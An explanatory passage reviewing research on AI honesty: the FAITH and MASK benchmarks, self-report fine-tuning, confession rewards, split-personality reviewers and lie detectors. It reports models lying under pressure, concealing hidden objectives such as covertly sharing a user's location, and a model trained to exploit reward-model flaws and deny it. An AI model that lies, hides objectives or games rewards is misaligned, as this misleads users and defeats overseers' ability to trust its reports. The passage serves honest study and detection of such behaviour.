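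Developers can then apply the correction by giving readers a separate table of meanings for each subject, which few people would consult, or by having the system change the wording, as Yeh and colleagues do. In the example, the system would replace "likely" in history answers with a phrase that readers take to mean about 60%. Readers would then expect about 40 wrong answers out of 100 but still couldn't tell which ones.

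## Can a model be trained to report its own honesty?

A phrase such as "likely" describes the chance that an answer is right. FAITH also labels the model "Honest" or "not Honest" on each question, depending on whether the model's six sampled answers agree.

### What FAITH's second axis measures

There is a reasonable case for this rule. If a model answers "Sydney" in every sample, it is probably stating what it holds to be true, so "Unknown and Honest" describes its error well. A model that flatly states "It's Canberra" in one conversation and "It's Sydney" in another has either contradicted what it holds to be true or claimed more certainty than it has.

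But varying answers are usually a sign of doubt rather than deceit. Dong and colleagues themselves attribute a mix of right and wrong answers to "insufficient mastery of the knowledge", which isn't dishonesty. Semantic entropy also doesn't measure hedging, so a model can admit its doubt and still be labeled "not Honest". A model that repeats the same lie every time is labeled "Honest".

| What the model holds to be true | Six answers | FAITH's label | Is it honest? |
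|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital | "It's Sydney" × 6 | Unknown and Honest | Yes, but mistaken |
| Canberra is the capital | "It's Sydney" × 6 | Unknown and Honest | No |
| Undecided | "Perhaps Canberra" × 4, "Perhaps Sydney" × 2 | Known and not Honest | Yes |
| Undecided | "It's Canberra" × 4, "It's Sydney" × 2 | Known and not Honest | It overstates its certainty |

In the second row, both halves of the label are wrong, because the model has the knowledge and is lying about it.

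The axis therefore measures how stable the model's answers are, so "consistent" and "inconsistent" would be more accurate names. Measuring stability is useful for improving factuality, but detecting lies requires separate evidence of what the model holds to be true.

### Separating lies from mistakes

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get this evidence by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. Their benchmark has 1,500 test cases, and they keep 500 private to detect overfitting. Each case concerns a fact with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact. It might ask for a press statement for a client who wants poverty to look lower.

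In neutral conversations, the model also answers a direct question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it then answers two related questions. If all these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, *B*. Otherwise, the model has no belief, and none of its statements about the fact count as lies.

Another language model identifies the position taken in the pressured response. The tested model is accurate if its belief matches the truth, and it lies if that position contradicts its belief. A model that wrongly believes the rate was below 5% and repeats this under pressure is inaccurate but honest. When a model's answers vary even without pressure, FAITH classifies it as "not Honest", but MASK would usually classify it as having no belief and therefore not lying.

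Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead. The benchmark uses scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but it doesn't test for intent directly.

In a test of 30 models, GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. No reported model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but to have lower honesty scores (−0.60).

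The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so evasive responses and cases where the model has no belief count as fully honest. Scale AI's *MASK* (2025), a leaderboard for the benchmark, reports that these cases make up roughly 25–35% of responses. This scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models answered the belief questions more consistently and so had more beliefs to contradict. A small model that answers them erratically has no belief to contradict, so its responses can't count as lies.

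Some later models score much higher. The 2026 figures below come from Anthropic, as reported in Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) and in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of the company's system cards.

| Model | Honesty score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | Ren and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues |
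| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% | Scale AI |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 95.3% | Scale AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.4% | Mashable |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | Mashable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | Mashable |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since Scale AI uses only the private cases and Anthropic ran its own tests. Even among Anthropic's figures, newer models don't always do better. The score is the share of cases in which the model didn't lie, whether or not it told the truth. If a model that scores 95% evaded or had no belief in 30% of cases, it was explicitly honest in 65% and lied in 5%, so about one in 14 of its definite statements was a lie.

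The score also partly reflects obedience. According to Scale AI, 15–25% of the pressure prompts in most categories, and about half of those on disinformation, directly ask the model to contradict its belief. When a model follows such an instruction, its answer is false, but we learn little about whether it would lie without being told to.

MASK doesn't test whether a model admits doubt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers overconfidence separately and reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. Other tests, such as Yang and colleagues' honesty score, use "honesty" to mean admitting ignorance. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) evaluated more than 30 models for Dutch government work and found that highly factual models weren't necessarily honest in this sense. A model could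 do well on such a test and still lie under pressure.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its own lies. After each pressured response, they used a new prompt to try to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether the response was honest. Excluding evasive responses, GPT-4o's reports matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases. If between a quarter and a third of its responses were evasive or reflected no belief, always reporting a lie would have matched the labels in about 59–67% of cases. GPT-4o's reports therefore contained information about its lies, even without training to make the reports more honest.

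### Training models to admit mistakes

The pressure that makes a model lie can still apply when it is asked whether it lied. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit simple errors would also make it admit something it had been told to hide. Their method, *self-report fine-tuning*, uses 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. In half of the 770 training examples, the model answers correctly and then confirms that its answer was true. In the other half, it gives a false answer and then admits this when asked.

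The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples and tested it on four long tasks with a hidden objective. In one, the model had to organise a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. It was instructed to keep the hidden objective confidential. They then asked it whether it had a secret objective.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model nearly always did when it had one, and it confessed at most 1% of the time when it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98. In longer interrogations, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. Giving the model an innocent cover story to use if questioned made no difference on three of the four tasks.

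This is a large effect for such simple training, but part of it may come from the model becoming less obedient, since it was told to keep its objective secret and has to disobey to confess. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 followed the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user 72% of the time before fine-tuning and 61% after. Li and colleagues think this decline contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

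When the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and left the false answers as context, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. Its ability to detect a hidden objective also fell sharply on two tasks. Adding an instruction to answer falsely partly restored the effect. The model seems to learn more from admitting errors it would produce itself than from admitting errors supplied to it.

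To separate belief from truth, another experiment used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. In one version of the training data, the model rejected its usual wrong answer and confirmed the correct one. In the other, it did the reverse, so its reports matched its apparent belief but were factually wrong.

Training on the factually correct reports almost eliminated the effect on hidden objectives, while training on reports that matched the model's belief restored much of it. This supports treating a settled false answer as an honest error, as FAITH does. It also suggests that a developer could weaken a model's honesty by training it to call its sincere mistakes false. However, the researchers still inferred the model's belief from the consistency of its repeated answers.

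After self-report fine-tuning, the model still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, and a monitoring model caught it no more often. The method makes misconduct easier to discover but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues tested only objectives given in the prompt, and a model that acquired an objective during training might not be able to describe it.

The model may not need to remember its own reasoning to confess. In one variant, the original GPT-4.1 did the task and the fine-tuned model then answered questions about the transcript. Detection got slightly worse and the details got harder to extract, but the fine-tuned model still did far better than the original. Much of the information was apparently in the transcript, including the instructions that contained the hidden objective.

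### A separate reward for confessing

Reinforcement learning can encourage dishonesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards based on checkable results teach a model to make claims it can't support. It proposes a way to predict this before training and a training schedule that avoids it. However, the experiments cover only small models on a synthetic task, code and school mathematics.

In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a different approach, which they tested on GPT-5-Thinking. After its main answer, the model writes a second output, a *confession*, that reports whether it misbehaved. The reward for the confession depends only on whether it is honest and has no effect on the reward for the main answer.

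Suppose a model has to write a program and takes a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a single reward covers everything and admitting the shortcut lowers it, the model does best by hiding the shortcut. Separate rewards remove this incentive:

| Reward | Model hides the shortcut | Model admits the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward for everything | 1 | 0 |
| Separate reward for the answer | 1 | 1 |
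| Separate reward for the confession | 0 | 1 |

Separate rewards let the model confess to a shortcut without losing reward, but they don't discourage the shortcut itself, so developers still need another way to do that.

The table assumes that the judge always recognises an honest confession. Suppose instead that it accepts a true admission with probability *a* and catches a false denial with probability *d*. Admitting the shortcut then earns *a* on average, and denying it earns 1 − *d*. Honesty pays if

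$$a > 1-d$$

If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and catches 30% of false denials, the model still gets more reward on average for honesty (0.95) than for lying (0.70). The judge can therefore miss most lies, as long as it accepts true admissions. But if it never catches a lie, the model gets at least as much reward by denying everything. The judge also has to reject false confessions, or the model could learn to confess to things it hasn't done.

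*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that the confessions had a low rate of false negatives, meaning misbehaviour that the model didn't admit. Such a rate needs a clear denominator. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 100 responses and doesn't admit it in 4 of those, the rate is 4% of all responses but 40% of the responses where it misbehaved.

Dietz and colleagues separate the confession from the answer more completely. They train a small set of added weights that stay off while the main model answers. The software then turns them on, and the resulting "honest persona" reviews the answer. Training the added weights therefore can't make the main model's answers worse, whereas OpenAI's method and self-report fine-tuning both change the weights that produce the answers.

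They tested the persona on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. For example, Llama mentioned countries' populations where they weren't relevant because it had learned that the reward model rewarded this. Since the flaws are fictional, an outside reader can't easily tell which responses exploit them.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses wrongly flagged |
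|---|---|---|
| The trained model itself | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 1.7% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 4.7% |

In its review, the persona often named the invented flaw, which ordinary Llama had no information about, so it had access to something the main model had learned. But this doesn't show that the persona recalled why the model had written a particular response. The persona shares the main model's weights, so it could have read the text afresh and recognised features that the reward model scores highly.

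One result points in this direction. In another version, the added weights stayed off while the software processed the answer, so the persona worked from the main model's original internal states. Average accuracy fell from 96.0% to between 84.8% and 87.3%, so letting the persona reprocess the answer helped. A useful control would be to show the persona text by another writer that contains the same features. If it still claimed to have exploited the reward model, it would be recognising the features rather than reporting its own reasons. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several review prompts, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

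### Checking a report about honesty

Researchers can check a model's statement "I'm probably wrong" by comparing its answer with a reference answer. That comparison isn't enough to confirm the statement "I lied", because a false answer could be a sincere mistake. Researchers also need to know what the model held to be true when it answered, and asking the model would only produce another report that needs checking.

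*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circular problem in testing lie detectors. Researchers need examples in which a model believes the opposite of what it says, but showing that it does is already a form of lie detection, so they can only use lies that some other method can detect. The three researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie or hide things. They found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply without any corresponding belief.

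Errors in the evidence about beliefs also limit what a test can show. If a self-report is right with probability *q* and the researchers' labels are independently wrong with probability *e*, the two agree with probability

$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e$$

MASK's automated labels matched labels based on human judgement in 86.4% of a validation sample. If *e* is therefore 0.136, even perfect self-reports would agree with the automated labels only 86.4% of the time. GPT-4o's 83.6% agreement would then mean its reports were right about 96% of the time. This estimate is rough because the validation sample covered other models and included evasive responses. The human check tested how well the judge read the responses, but it didn't test whether the neutral answers revealed the model's real beliefs.

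The simplest way to get better evidence of what a model believes is to ask it when it has no reason to lie, as MASK does. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant, checked with five samples. It keeps only the questions on which this answer is correct, then tests whether detectors can recover the belief while the model plays a character who denies it. This works for lies that depend on a role, but if the model also lies consistently as an ordinary assistant, the lie is counted as its default belief, a weakness shared by FAITH's rule.

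To build their training data, Dietz and colleagues gave a model the same task with a neutral prompt and with one designed to encourage misbehaviour. Another model saw both responses when it wrote the target review. A difference between the responses can suggest that the first model knew a better answer, although the second prompt might also have changed what that model believed.

Cooney and colleagues test whether a model's belief affects its behavior on tasks where it isn't asked about that belief. For example, they trained models to secretly believe that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When one of these models translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker. On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, the newer of their two base models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time on average. This behavior is better evidence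 than a direct answer because the model uses the information without being asked to report it.

The researchers also kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. They then tested lie detectors on 13 models trained this way and compared the results with those for models that were only told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

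| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: balanced accuracy | Trained lies: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe read as the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

All three got much worse on trained lies. The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), so part of its failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations. The second probe did best, which suggests that asking the model about a lie can bring out a signal in its activations even when it denies lying.

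A language model that read the written reasoning detected the trained lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this detector. It would be less useful for a model whose reasoning didn't reveal its intentions.

Models that already conceal information could provide more realistic tests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses two censored models and measures how many known facts different techniques get them to reveal. The facts come from GPT-4.1-mini, so a censored model may omit one because it is concealing it or because it never learned it. A fact that the model reveals under one technique but omits under another is better evidence of concealment.

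Another reply is to expect less of these reports. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, from a weak hope, that they can help auditors find misconduct. A detector can help auditors even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. Confessions can help too, because an auditor can investigate the reported misconduct without determining what the model believed.

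When lies are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest answers than lies. On one large model, the best of Cooney and colleagues' detectors that didn't read the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. Suppose it catches 91% of lies and clears 91% of honest answers, and 1% of answers are lies. Of 10,000 answers, it would correctly flag 91 lies and wrongly flag 891 honest answers, so only about 9% of flagged answers would be lies. A flag would be too weak as evidence to accuse a model of lying, but an auditor who started with the flagged answers would find lies about nine times as often as one who picked answers at random.
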